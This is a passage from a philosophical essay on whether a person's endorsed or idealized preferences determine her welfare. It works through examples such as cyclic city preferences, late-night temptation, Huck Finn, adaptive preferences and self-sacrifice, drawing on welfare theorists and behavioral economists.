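These accounts are plausible because people often want the wrong things out of ignorance, as the orphan monk may. But Noggle describes how each correction for ignorance leads to another, until the preferences that count belong to someone the actual person would hardly recognize.

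Information can correct Helen's scores in the table. If she learned that San Francisco's theaters were as good as New York's, she would lose her reason for preferring New York, and San Francisco would rank first. But if she already has the facts right, the informed Helen could have the same cycle, and more facts wouldn't determine how much theater should count. Brandt and Railton could require the informed person to be consistent as well as informed. That would guarantee that she had a ranking, but it wouldn't determine which one.

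### Desires that form a system

Michael Smith requires more of the idealized person. His subject in *Internal Reasons* is what people have reason to do, which may differ from what is good for them. *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008) explains that, for Smith, what a person has reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do. He takes most of his account from Bernard Williams, but adds that someone who deliberates well will try to make her desires systematically justifiable. She looks for more general desires that explain and support her particular ones, and gives up those that don't fit. Smith rejects Williams's view that people's reasons are relative to the desires they start with. Whether he is right depends on whether reflection would lead different people to the same desires.

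Helen could follow this method and still not know where to live. A general desire to live where she does her best work would justify putting New York first, but a desire to stay cheerful all year would justify putting Los Angeles first. Either desire would fit two of her preferences into a sensible plan and give her grounds for dropping the third. Hills denies that making one's desires systematic is a necessary part of rational deliberation. Helen's case gives this view at least some support, because a general desire's ability to organize her preferences is no reason to adopt it when another would organize them equally well.

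Laura Ekstrom (1993), in *A coherence theory of autonomy*, explains autonomy through coherence among the attitudes a person has evaluated and judged to meet some standard of goodness. According to Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, Ekstrom calls these attitudes the person's character. A person's "most true or central" self is the part of her character that fits together, and she acts autonomously when she acts on an attitude from that part. She can then give several reasons for her action that support one another.

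Ekstrom gives three grounds for identifying the person with these attitudes. The attitudes tend to last because they support one another, they are the ones she will be most willing to defend, and she can act on them without inner conflict. Ruth's wish to sleep would pass this test if it fitted with her wish to do her job well and to be patient with her friends, but the craving has no such support.

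The account is more useful for Ruth than for Helen, who can defend each of her preferences. If Helen has spent her life in the theater, her other commitments may support New York best, but if she has also spent years campaigning against cars, they may support San Francisco equally well. The account provides no way to choose between two coherent groups of attitudes.

Evanston objects that a person may have been given her coherent self by others. She describes a housewife brought up to believe that women naturally find fulfillment in serving their families. The woman's life has gone smoothly, and her happiness confirms this belief. Inner conflict might have made her uneasy enough to question her upbringing. This is an objection to coherence as a standard of autonomy, and Ekstrom can reply that her account of the self includes a person's ability to refashion her character. Still, the woman has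 little reason to use that ability as long as she feels no conflict.

### Central and peripheral desires

Noggle argues that some desires are more central to a person than others. He pictures her mind as a web of beliefs and desires. The core consists of her convictions, her main projects and some desires that nearly everyone has, such as those for food and love. Other desires depend on the core, and she can lose many of them without becoming a different sort of person. When a higher-order preference conflicts with a core desire, Noggle counts the core desire as the one that belongs to the self.

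This gives him a way to limit idealization. He would correct mistakes in a person's peripheral desires and leave her core desires largely intact, so that she can still identify with the corrected person. If Helen has organized her life around theater and merely dislikes the cold, she should give theater more weight, which puts New York first.

Centrality works less well when the conflict is in the core, as it seems to be for Randy. Noggle thinks that if Randy has to give up either his principles or friendship, he is partly asking what kind of person to be, which is like asking which game to play rather than which move to make. Randy can still decide using the core values he isn't questioning. Noggle also admits in a footnote that most people probably have more than one core and that comparisons of centrality may not be perfectly transitive. If so, Helen could replace one cycle with another,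 finding theater more central to her than avoiding cars, avoiding cars more central than her comfort in winter, and her comfort more central than theater.

### Which attitudes to idealize

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. Idealizing a person can mean giving her information or experience she lacks, or working out what she already values by removing inconsistencies. Dorsey thinks that anyone who bases a person's good on her attitudes has to idealize them, though not in the way most such theorists suppose. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), he also argued that the relevant attitudes are a person's beliefs about what is good for her rather than her desires.

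If Dorsey is right about beliefs, Helen has a better reason to repair her cycle than the threat of a money pump. She believes that New York would be better for her than San Francisco, San Francisco better than Los Angeles, and Los Angeles better than New York. Assuming that "better for her" is transitive, at least one of these beliefs must be false. People ordinarily find out which of their beliefs are false by checking them against the facts. But if Helen's beliefs, once consistent, are what make a city good for her, she has no separate fact to check them against, so she can't find out where her mistake is.

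### Values that fit a person's emotions

On value-fulfillment accounts, Helen can also consult her emotions. Valerie Tiberius, who has done most to develop these accounts, holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfills values that suit her and that she can fulfill together over time. As Raibley explains, Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias think that a goal isn't fully a person's value if it doesn't suit her emotional nature well, because she is then unlikely to stay committed to it.

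Raibley begins with a similar theory. To value something, a person must have a lasting favorable attitude to it for its own sake, see that attitude as part of who she is, and let it guide her feelings and decisions. Realizing her values through her own activity is good for her, and failing to do so is bad for her, in proportion to how important those values are to her. On this theory, a man who would like loggers to stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest, but never does anything about it, gains nothing when they stop.

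As it stands, the theory implies that Claudia is doing rather well, since she has most of what she values. An example from Nomy Arpaly raises a worse problem. Korsgaard described someone who sees a piece of cake, steps back from her desire to eat it, decides that it isn't worth the calories, and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly points out that a woman with severe anorexia who weighs less than 85 pounds could have the same thoughts. If she is committed to staying thin, the theory implies that refusing the cake is good for her in at least one respect. Raibley finds this very hard to believe.

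Raibley's solution starts from the claim that values matter to welfare because having them and acting on them is central to being an agent, someone who sets goals and pursues them over time. But agents also need health, drives such as hunger, and emotions that help them judge how things are going. Raibley therefore measures a person's welfare by how closely her life resembles that of an agent who functions well in all these ways. Such an agent realizes her values and is healthy enough to go on doing so. Her values are compatible with one another, and she revises them in response to evidence, including evidence about her own feelings. The woman with anorexia is destroying the health she needs to work, dance or look after anyone she loves.

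Raibley saw that even this wouldn't be enough for Claudia. If she had learned to manage her stress well enough to keep succeeding, she would count as doing well. He therefore added that a well-functioning agent has values that conflict little with her drives and emotions. Such conflict is bad for a person in itself. Tiberius and Plakias would say that Claudia doesn't fully value her career, because her commitment to it is bound to be unstable. Raibley's reply to this kind of explanation is that people can be steadily committed to values that make them miserable.

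He also indicates that when a value conflicts with a drive or emotion that the person can't easily change, she should change the value. So if New York makes Helen miserable every January and nothing helps, she has a strong reason to live in Los Angeles, even though theater is more central to her life than the weather.

This is the best of the proposals for choosing among the repairs, because it relies on something that affects how Helen's life goes and that she can't alter by changing her mind. But it departs from the idea that her endorsement settles the matter. Claudia has thought about her choice, made no factual mistake and doesn't regret it, yet Raibley still says her values ought to change. He accepts that a person's values are usually, but not always, a reliable guide to her welfare.

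Fit can also come about in the wrong way. If an illness changed a woman's feelings so that starving herself no longer troubled her, it would remove the conflict without making her better off. *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision‐Making Capacity* (2026) discusses psychiatric disorders in which emotional states lead to severely self-destructive behavior, under the heading of "tyrannical coherence". Raibley can answer that the woman is still ruining her health. That seems right, but then her health, not coherence, explains what is wrong with her life.

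Finally, what fits a person depends on what she can change. If a bright lamp on her desk kept Helen cheerful through the winter, she would have much less reason to choose Los Angeles, and New York and San Francisco might suit her about equally well. There might then be no fact about which was better for her until she had moved to one and made a life there. Defenders of coherence can accept this, since many people could live well in more than one way. But a friend couldn't find out in advance which city was better for Helen by making her preferences coherent.

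## The case that people have no coherent set of values

If no amount of tidying up Helen's preferences shows which city is best for her, there may be no answer. Some philosophers and economists think that nobody has an underlying set of values for a friend or an economist to consult.

The mildest version of this view is that people's preferences conflict. Hardly anyone denies that, and Frankfurt, Watson and Ekstrom all designed their accounts to deal with it. A bolder version is that no part of a person, such as her calm judgment or her higher-order preferences, has the authority to determine what she values when the parts conflict. Some philosophers also claim that such conflict is not a defect, so a person may have no reason to get rid of it. Evidence that preferences conflict is not enough to establish either of the other two claims.

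Jeff Sebo's *Multiplicity, self-narrative, and akrasia* (2014) describes someone who values her career a bit more than her family while she is at work, and her family a bit more than her career while she is at home. Neither attitude has to be a craving. Even if she reflected carefully in both places, what she endorsed would still depend on where she was.

### Preferences beneath the mistakes

Many behavioral economists accept that people choose inconsistently but still want to measure welfare by preferences. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front of the counter, and Sunstein and Thaler think she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment. They take this judgment to be what customers would choose if they had full attention,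 complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who take this approach picture each customer as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists attribute inconsistent choices to the shell and try to work out what the agent inside would have chosen. The approach works only if that agent's preferences stay the same however the director arranges the food, because otherwise she can't use them to choose an arrangement.

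To see whether removing mistakes would produce coherent preferences, Infante and colleagues imagine two people, Joe and SuperReasoner. Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that nothing he knows or values makes either one better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it breaks no principle of sound reasoning, so he chooses just as Joe does.

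If a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking, and the director would learn nothing about what Joe prefers.

The argument holds only if SuperReasoner's reasons don't settle the choice. Infante and colleagues don't show how often this is the case, and if Joe had diabetes, the facts might well favor the fruit. But they are right that economists who rely on a complete set of hidden preferences should give some reason to believe it exists.

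The rational agent inside a person might be what psychologists call System 2, the slow, reflective thinking that they distinguish from fast, automatic thinking, or System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

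They also criticized Hausman for recommending that economists purify preferences before using them as evidence of welfare. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to his response, they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

### Coherence as something to aim at

Infante and colleagues ask what people achieve by correcting their preferences, using the statistician Leonard Savage's account of correcting his own. The economist Maurice Allais had offered Savage two choices between gambles. Savage later described the gambles as a lottery in which one of a hundred tickets would be drawn.

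| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table shows why these preferences conflict with his own theory of rational choice. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4.

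Savage then asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he let his feelings about a further choice decide. He could have satisfied his theory equally well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2.

Savage can answer that he never needed a hidden preference, because he had accepted a standard of rationality and thought he should live up to it. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the purification of preferences similarly. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, and doesn't assume that she has a flawless reasoner inside her. On this view, coherence is an ideal that people can approach even if nobody starts out with it.

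This seems a reasonable ideal, but anyone who defends coherence as an ideal gives up the claim that correcting someone's preferences reveals what she preferred all along. Helen could also satisfy the ideal with any of three rankings.

Another reply is that people are coherent enough for most purposes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone buying electricity would rather pay less for the same amount. If a complicated tariff leads her to choose the more expensive supplier, it is reasonable to say she has made a mistake.

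The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have a method that uses whatever coherence a person's choices have. It ranks one option above another only if the person's choice between them stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Ruth would choose the cheaper of two identical phone contracts at any hour. But she would choose sleep over videos at noon and videos over sleep at midnight, so if the hour is irrelevant, the method doesn't rank them.

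Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring choices that a person makes when something impairs her thinking or her ability to carry out her plans. If tiredness counts as an impairment, only Ruth's choice at noon remains, and sleep ranks first. But someone has to decide whether a miserable day makes her a worse or a better judge of what she needs. Partial coherence may well be enough to settle most of what Ruth buys, but not the question she would bring to a friend.

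### Motives that bargain over time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie rejects the explanation that Ruth changes her mind between noon and midnight because she is a consistent person surprised by a craving. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2003), he argues that cues come before almost every reward and that people learn what the cues predict. After a few nights, Ruth should therefore expect the craving and allow for it. Addicts often take precautions, which shows that they expect to lapse, but they lapse anyway.

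Ainslie's own explanation is based on how a reward loses value when a person has to wait for it. Economists usually assume that the value falls by a constant percentage for each hour of delay. If so, the passage of time alone can never reverse someone's preference between two rewards. Experiments on animals and people have repeatedly found instead that the value falls steeply over short delays and much more gently over long ones. A common formula divides the size of the reward by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay and *k* measures the person's impatience.

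Suppose that Ruth's *k* is 0.1 per hour, that watching videos at 11 p.m. has a size of 6, and that waking up rested at 7 a.m. has a size of 10.

| Time at which Ruth compares them | Value of the videos | Value of waking up rested |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 p.m. | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 p.m. | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Before nine Ruth prefers sleep, and after nine she prefers the videos. She has learned nothing in between, and neither reward has changed size. She knows at noon what she will want later, so she can take precautions, such as installing the app that locks her phone.

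Ruth can also resist the videos without the app if she treats tonight as a test case, believing that she will do tomorrow whatever she does tonight. At 11 p.m., two nights of videos are then worth 7.8 to her and two rested mornings 7.9, so she goes to bed. Over a week the gap widens, with the videos worth 10.9 and the rested mornings 12.8. Ainslie thinks willpower works this way. A person's choices on successive nights are like moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Tonight's Ruth would most like to watch videos and have every later Ruth go to bed early.

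The bargain lasts only as long as she believes in it. If she expects to scroll tomorrow whatever she does tonight, she is back to comparing 6.0 with 5.6. The same rewards can therefore lead her to scroll or to sleep, depending on what she predicts about herself. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie accepts that, on his model, a person's incentives don't determine a unique set of preferences.

Any order in Ruth's choices emerges from competition among her motives, and no part of her is in charge of this bargaining. Ainslie therefore compares the ego to Adam Smith's unseen hand. He later argues in *Recursive Self-Prediction* that foresight and this discount curve are enough to explain how people develop their higher mental processes.

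This is good evidence that no single part of the mind rules the rest, but it isn't evidence against giving some motives priority. Ainslie himself treats a person's longest-range interest as the basic test of rationality. A defender of endorsement can say that Ruth serves that interest better when she decides at noon, which is probably true most nights.

But Ainslie also warns that people who control themselves with rules can become compulsive. If Ruth never allowed an exception, she would go without the videos even after the bad days when they do her good. Psychotherapists have often blamed their patients' misery on excessive self-control, as Freud did with the punitive superego. Even if the motive that prevails in the bargaining is Ruth's most farsighted one, following it may make her too strict with herself.

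### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes what he learned at Sunday school, that people who help a slave escape go to hell. He writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him. Then he remembers Jim's kindness and their companionship on the river, tears up the letter and says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell." *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) uses this scene to raise the question of which side of the conflict is the real Huck.

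Huck, like Ruth, has made a judgment about what to do and has a stubborn inclination to do something else. It was natural to identify Ruth with her judgment, but most readers identify Huck with his inclination. If values are the principles a person would calmly defend, as Watson held, then Huck's values require him to turn Jim in, and his loyalty to Jim is no more his own than the squash player's urge to hit his opponent.

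Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, think this gets Huck wrong. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgment, and they call Huck's case inverse akrasia because he does the right thing by acting against his. On their account, a person deserves more praise or blame for an action when its motives are better integrated into her whole personality. Motives are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's concern for Jim can meet this test even if Huck doesn't approve of it.

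The philosopher Sripada identifies a person's deep self with what she cares about, whether or not she judges it worthwhile, and he does not require the deep self to be unified. Doug McConnell, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, explains that for Sripada deep selves are mosaics, in which cares often conflict and some are morally dubious or self-destructive. McConnell applies this to people who seek treatment for addiction, relapse, and then steal and lie to pay for drugs. On the mosaic view, they may care about what they do in a relapse as well as about recovering.

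Philosophers disagree about whether Huck is a good example. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the whole novel, especially the last chapters, doesn't support Arpaly's use of it. In those chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly long and cruel scheme for freeing Jim. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* treats the case as one of moral incapacity, meaning that Huck's character is why he can't bring himself to betray Jim. If so, he isn't weak-willed, but his loyalty is at least as much his own as Arpaly and Schroeder suppose.

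Frankfurt might also argue that Huck's case fits his view. As Chen notes, Frankfurt allows a person to endorse a desire that goes against his conscience, and Huck's outburst sounds like a decision. The story would count against Frankfurt only if Huck protected Jim while still wishing to be rid of his sympathy. It is easy to imagine Huck this way, and his loyalty would seem no less his own.

So an attitude can belong to someone who doesn't endorse it. That doesn't settle whether satisfying it is good for him, since Arpaly, Schroeder and Sripada are mainly concerned with praise and blame. Huck's friendship with Jim does seem good for him, and he would lose a great deal if he sent Jim back to slavery, whatever he thought of his own motives. But the desire to drink was also central to Sayre-McCord and Smith's alcoholic, so caring deeply about something doesn't show that getting it is good for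 the person.

### Whose good is at issue

Noggle's distinction between core and peripheral desires provides a reply that doesn't depend on endorsement to the mosaic view. He calls keeping a person's core intact "integrity".

Noggle imagines that he might become a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, who would want very different things. He would be appalled to learn that he was going to become the neo-Nazi, and the neo-Nazi's wishes are no evidence of what is good for Noggle now. Any assessment of a person's welfare must therefore start from a point of view she could adopt and still be herself.

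This gives a person whose values conflict a standard for choosing between them. Huck's conscience comes from Sunday school, but if he has built his life on the river around his friendship with Jim, Noggle can place that friendship at the core. He could then say that staying loyal to Jim is good for Huck, even though Huck thinks it is wicked.

Noggle also concedes that there is no sharp line between core and periphery. When a conflict reaches the core, as Randy's may, Noggle no longer treats it as purely a question about welfare. Randy may also need moral ideals or an idea of what makes a life admirable. Noggle likewise thinks welfare is only one consideration for someone choosing between being an underpaid social worker and a wealthy drug dealer. Integrity can thus guide Ruth if her habit is peripheral, but when someone's deepest commitments conflict, Noggle's account may not determine which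 choice would make her better off.

### Living with ambivalence

Frankfurt thinks such a person should commit wholeheartedly to one side. Patricia Marino disagrees in *Ambivalence, Valuational Inconsistency, and the Divided Self* (2011), arguing that valuing things that can't exist together is neither irrational nor self-defeating. D. Justin Coates, in *A Wholehearted Defense of Ambivalence* (2017), also argues that ambivalence isn't always a failing.

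Suppose that Sebo's worker is offered the job she has always wanted, in a city where she would see her children only at weekends. She could accept it and train herself to feel that the lost evenings didn't matter. That would end the conflict, but the evenings do matter, so she would understand her situation less well. If she stays ambivalent, she is more likely to call home, and to notice if the job stops being worth the time away from her children.

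Chen makes room for ambivalence by separating two kinds of identification that Frankfurt combined. A person identifies weakly with a desire if she actively endorses it, and strongly if she endorses it without conflict. Chen argues that weak identification is enough to make a desire the person's own. The worker can then own both her ambition and her wish to be at home, and she can act freely without either one becoming an outside force.

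Frankfurt's best reply is that a divided will prevents a person from pursuing her goals effectively, which is sometimes true. If the worker accepted the job, resigned after a month and then asked for it back, she might end up with neither a career nor much time with her children. Defenders of ambivalence can agree that this would be bad for her. But she needs only to keep to a decision, and she can do that while still minding what she gave up. Frankfurt's argument supports having enough unity to act, but it gives her no reason to choose one side over the other.

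### Judging institutions by opportunities

Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea that people have an inner rational agent, thinks economists should stop asking which preferences are really a person's own. With his opportunity criterion, they would judge institutions by what those institutions allow people to choose. One set of options is better for a person than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. Economists would not need to know what she would pick, or whether she would pick the same thing tomorrow.

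Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's book on the subject, explains that economists want to avoid paternalism by relying on people's own choices, but those choices vary with circumstances that don't seem to matter. Sugden responds by changing whom economists advise. Welfare economists usually imagine themselves advising a benevolent planner, but Infante and colleagues suggest that they could address citizens directly and treat public officials as the citizens' agents. Joe may know that he takes whatever is at the front of the counter and still want the cafeteria to let him.

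The criterion works best where one arrangement gives people all the options of another and more, but often neither arrangement does. A phone with a lock lets Ruth bind herself at noon but removes an option at half past eleven that night. Neither set of options contains the other, so the phone's maker can't just choose the larger set and needs some idea of which opportunities are worth more to her.

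Opportunities are also not the same as welfare. A dealer who lets Helen exchange leases gives her more choices, even if she ends up back in Los Angeles with $30 less. Sugden can say that the choices were hers to make. That may be a good reason for the law to leave the dealer alone, but it doesn't show that Helen is better off.

Some people can't choose at all. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using earlier survey answers that contradict one another. They would allow her to adjust the answers into a consistent ranking, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered the patient's hidden preferences. But she could adjust them in more than one way, and to choose between the resulting rankings she needs some view of what would be good for the patient.

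## The case that endorsement can be wrong about welfare

Suppose a woman's preferences have none of the faults of Helen's or Joe's. They form one consistent ranking, she knows the relevant facts, and she endorses them all. She could still knowingly prefer something that is bad for her. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who observes that someone who cares about honesty or dignity may refuse to lie or grovel, even when refusing harms her greatly and helps nobody else. If her welfare consisted in getting whatever she preferred on the whole, this harmful choice would be the best thing for her, which Adams considers a paradox.

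### Self-sacrifice

Mark Overvold developed a general argument from cases like this. A person sacrifices herself only if she acts voluntarily, knows what she will lose by it, and ends up worse off than she could have been. But someone who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do. If she is also fully informed, a theory that ranks lives by her informed preferences implies that she has done what is best for her, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible.

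Overvold describes a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons finish their education and live happily. Suppose that if he had lived, he would have felt guilty at times but had a long and satisfying life, and that he knew all this and still preferred to die.

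Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that a desire theory can compare the father's two possible lives by adding up how far each would satisfy the desires he would have while living it, rather than by which life he prefers. Suppose his wish for his sons' education counts for 50, and the rest of a long life would bring him 300. Dying gives him 50, while living gives him 250, which is 300 minus 50 for the frustrated wish. He therefore gives up 200 for his sons, which can count as a sacrifice under the theory.

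This reply defends the desire theory but not endorsement as the measure of welfare. The father has considered both lives with full information, but on this theory the sum of his wants determines his welfare, even against his own preference. Adding up wants also caused the problem in Parfit's drug example. If Heathwood switched to Parfit's global preferences, he could say that the addiction is bad for the addict, but he would also have to say that dying is best for the father.

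In a later paper, Heathwood considers a sacrifice too small to affect anyone's future. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. You seem to have given something up, even though you got the outcome you preferred throughout.

Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it appealing. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who is longing for a country walk when a depressed acquaintance asks for his company. Gosling goes with a sinking heart. He chose the visit, so in one sense he wanted it, but it didn't appeal to him. Heathwood thinks that only desires involving genuine attraction matter to welfare, and that their strength depends on how much the thing appeals to the person. On this view, you made a sacrifice in letting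 your friend eat the pizza, because eating it yourself appealed to you and your friend's eating it did not.

The restriction also works well for the honest woman. If she loves honesty, lying would have harmed her too, so she may have lost less by telling the truth than it seems. If she told the truth only because she thought she ought to, she gained nothing to offset the harm. The restriction is also better than excluding every desire that concerns other people or ideals because, as Heathwood points out, a fan who badly wants his team to win is better off when it does.

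But on this theory endorsement contributes very little to welfare. Ruth may want, on reflection, to sleep without finding sleep appealing, while at midnight the videos do appeal to her. Satisfying her wish to sleep then does her no good in itself. Sleep is better for her only if it lets her have more of what will appeal to her later.

Heathwood considers a being that plays chess to win but doesn't care at all whether it wins. He denies that winning benefits it, which seems right if the being is like a chess computer. His view is less clearly right for a depressed woman who finishes a nursing degree by willpower while nothing appeals to her. She may come to love the work when she recovers. If she never recovers, Heathwood has to say that finishing the degree did her no good in itself, although she valued and worked hard for it.

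A defender of endorsement might instead ask the father which life would be better *for him*, and he would presumably choose the longer one. This respects his judgment and allows for self-sacrifice, but the defender would then need to explain what makes his judgment true.

### Preferences that deprivation has shaped

Someone who has never had much may not know what they are giving up. Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. His example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thinks it is better to train oneself deliberately not to want what one can't have, because that doesn't involve deceiving oneself as the fox does.

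Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma didn't protest and seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. If her acceptance determined what was good for her, she would have nothing to gain from fairer pay. Serene Khader, who writes about development policy, similarly argues that bad circumstances can deform people's wants, and that a policy of satisfying preferences would oblige governments to satisfy the deformed ones.

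In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) thinks that Nussbaum has misunderstood Jayamma. For Baber, preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it when adequately informed. The fox would have jumped for the grapes whenever they came within reach, so he still preferred them even though he had stopped yearning for them. Similarly, Baber has lost her craving for cheese while dieting, but she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight.

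Jayamma would likewise take a better job if anyone offered her one. She doesn't dwell on what she can't change, because she would rather do her present job without frustration than do it angrily. Baber concludes that a preference theory correctly implies that Jayamma is badly off because she can't get what she prefers, and that a better job would help her more than learning to put up with this one.

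Baber is right that putting up with something isn't the same as preferring it. She also complains that Nussbaum never asked Jayamma what she thought her rights were, which is a good reason to be careful about calling Jayamma's preferences deformed. But Baber's reply does little to support endorsement as the measure of welfare, because it depends on what Jayamma would choose if she were informed, not on what she actually endorses.

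Baber also accepts that some preferences are adaptive, although she thinks they are less common than her opponents suggest. Suppose the kiln did offer Jayamma a promotion. She understands the work and the pay, and refuses because she believes women shouldn't supervise men. Her preference is informed and endorsed, and it may fit everything else she values. Asking her to consider its origins may not change her mind, because she would judge them by standards that have the same origins.

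Still, a preference isn't bad just because it adapted. A runner who ruins her knee may take up swimming and come to love it so much that she wouldn't go back to running. Her preferences also changed to fit what she could do, but few people would call them deformed. Anyone who wants to treat her case differently from Jayamma's needs some idea of what is worth having.

Nussbaum accepts this and starts from a list of central human capabilities, but she also gives weight to people's own experience. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women who lacked a reliable supply of clean water and hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government program raised the subject, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and Nussbaum says they wouldn't choose to go back. A defender of informed preferences can say that these women simply learned more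 about their situation. That seems right for the village, but it wouldn't apply to a Jayamma who knows the facts and still refuses the promotion.

Nussbaum mainly asks what constitutions should guarantee, and a person can have a right to something that wouldn't improve her life. But she thinks the same defects also make existing preferences a poor measure of how people are doing.

### The mathematician who counts grass

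People who have never lacked anything can also endorse odd aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example that John Rawls made famous. A brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about the lives open to her develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

Some philosophers think that counting grass is the best life for a woman who wants it more than any alternative she has considered, provided she is informed and isn't suffering from a neurosis. Others think she is wasting her life, however firmly she approves of it. The encyclopedia calls such a case "bedrock" because neither side has anything more basic to appeal to.

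People also fill in the story differently. If they imagine her as driven and joyless, they are imagining a compulsion, and Heathwood could agree that satisfying it does her no good. If they imagine her delighted, hedonists will say her life is going well. Some may be thinking of the theorems she could have proved, but her giving up mathematics might be a loss to the field without making her worse off. Even when the story rules out these confusions, people still disagree about whether her life is good for her.

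A defender of informed preferences can't avoid the problem by adding that the grass counter would stop if she knew that counting grass was worthless. Her preference would then depend on a separate truth about what is worthwhile, and that truth would explain what is good for her. This is why defenders usually imagine a person being informed only about facts that aren't about value.

### Wanting things because they are good

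The encyclopedia makes a more general objection, using Aristotle's remark that desire depends on opinion rather than the reverse. For example, a woman wants to write a great novel because she thinks it would be a good thing to do. She doesn't think it would be good because it would satisfy her desire. A theory that says the novel is good for her because it satisfies her desire seems to get the explanation backward.

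Some wants don't fit Aristotle's remark. Someone who prefers coffee to tea needn't think coffee is a better drink, and coffee may be good for her just because she likes it. A desire theorist can also say that people don't always think about what makes something good for them. A swimmer may pay attention to the water and not to her enjoyment, although the enjoyment makes swimming good for her.

These replies help less if the standard is endorsement, because endorsing something involves judging it. On Watson's account, Ruth decides whether she stands behind her wish to sleep by asking whether sleep is worth it. If she is trying to get the answer right, reaching an answer can't be what makes it right. So Watson's account, which best explained why the wish is her own, also gives a reason not to use her endorsement as the standard of her welfare. A defender could say the right answer is whatever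 Ruth would conclude after enough reflection, but then it is hard to see what she would be reflecting on.

Hedonists avoid this problem by saying that pleasure is good because it is pleasant, whatever anyone thinks of it. But their view implies that enough faint pleasure can outweigh a fulfilling life. In the encyclopedia's example, a soul chooses between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which has only very mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If a human year contained a thousand times as much pleasure as an oyster year, hedonism would rank the oyster's life higher once it lasted more than 80,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

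Objective-list theorists can explain why the woman wants to write the novel, since they think such achievements are good for people anyway. Critics call this elitist because it implies that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. According to the encyclopedia, a theory could be elitist and still be true. Deciding what belongs on the list takes reflective judgment, but so does choosing between theories of welfare.

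Hybrid theorists hold that things such as knowledge and friendship benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them.

| What determines her welfare | Counting grass with delight | Proving theorems while bored |
|---|---|---|
| Her endorsement | Good for her | Not good for her |
| Pleasure | Good for her | Not good for her |
| An objective list | Only the delight is good for her, if pleasure is on the list | The knowledge is good for her |
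| A hybrid of list and engagement | Only the delight is good for her, if pleasure is on the list | Not good for her |

The hybrid theory is appealing because it implies that a person should look for something worthwhile that she could also love. Her attitudes can prevent something from benefiting her, but they can't make it good. But if hardship had kept Jayamma from caring about education, a simple hybrid theory would imply that education couldn't benefit her until she came to care about it. A hybrid theorist can count what she would care about if she were informed, but then has to rely on a hypothetical version of her, as informed-preference theorists do.

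### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson don't have to choose among these theories, because they use preferences only as evidence of welfare, and only when people aim at their own good and are competent judges of it.

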